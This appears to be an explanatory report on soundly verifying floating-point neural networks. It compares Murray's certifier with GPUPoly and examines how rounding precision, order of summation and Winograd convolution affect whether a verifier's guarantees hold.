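Murray's certifier handles larger floating-point networks than the other methods do. His HIGGS network has about 4.2 million weights, and even his smallest model has more parameters than the largest program in NeuroCodeBench 2.0. He gives up completeness to reach this scale. Methods that try to settle every query exactly have so far worked only on much smaller floating-point networks.

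Accounting for rounding barely reduces the number of images that can be verified in binary64. The reduction is moderate and very uneven in binary32, and in binary16 neither Murray's certifier nor GPUPoly could verify any images. Many accelerators multiply in 16 bits but add in 32, which produces smaller errors than pure binary16 arithmetic. Murray expects that modeling this mixed arithmetic would make certification possible at low precision, but for now integer networks are the stronger option there.

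The assumptions matter most for the order of operations. A software verifier analyses the order written in the C code, so its verdict covers a compiled program only if the compiler keeps that order. Murray's bound covers every order. For example, the precision-dependent switch $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ gives 0 or 1 in binary32, depending on the order, and the bound allows an error of about 6, which covers both results.

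GPUPoly's developers also claim that their guarantees hold for any order of addition, and Murray assumes this. The claim looks too strong for long sums, because GPUPoly widens each product by one unit in its last place. The earlier example of adding ten ones to $2^{53}$ showed that a fixed allowance per number cannot cover every order. This is consistent with Szász and colleagues' finding that DeepPoly failed on their hardest order-dependent network.

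In slides presenting that study's results, the German automotive supplier Continental (2026) announced two verifiers designed for the problem, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic. "IBP" probably stands for interval bound propagation. According to the slides, the underlying algorithm handles the fact that floating-point addition gives different results in different orders, but the publication was still upcoming.

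Accounting for every order of summation doesn't cover every way to compute a layer. Winograd convolution multiplies transformed values, so it sums different products from those in Murray's formula. Murray tested only fully connected networks. Jia and Rinard had warned that users who want sound results have few choices, especially if they run accelerated implementations such as Winograd convolution.
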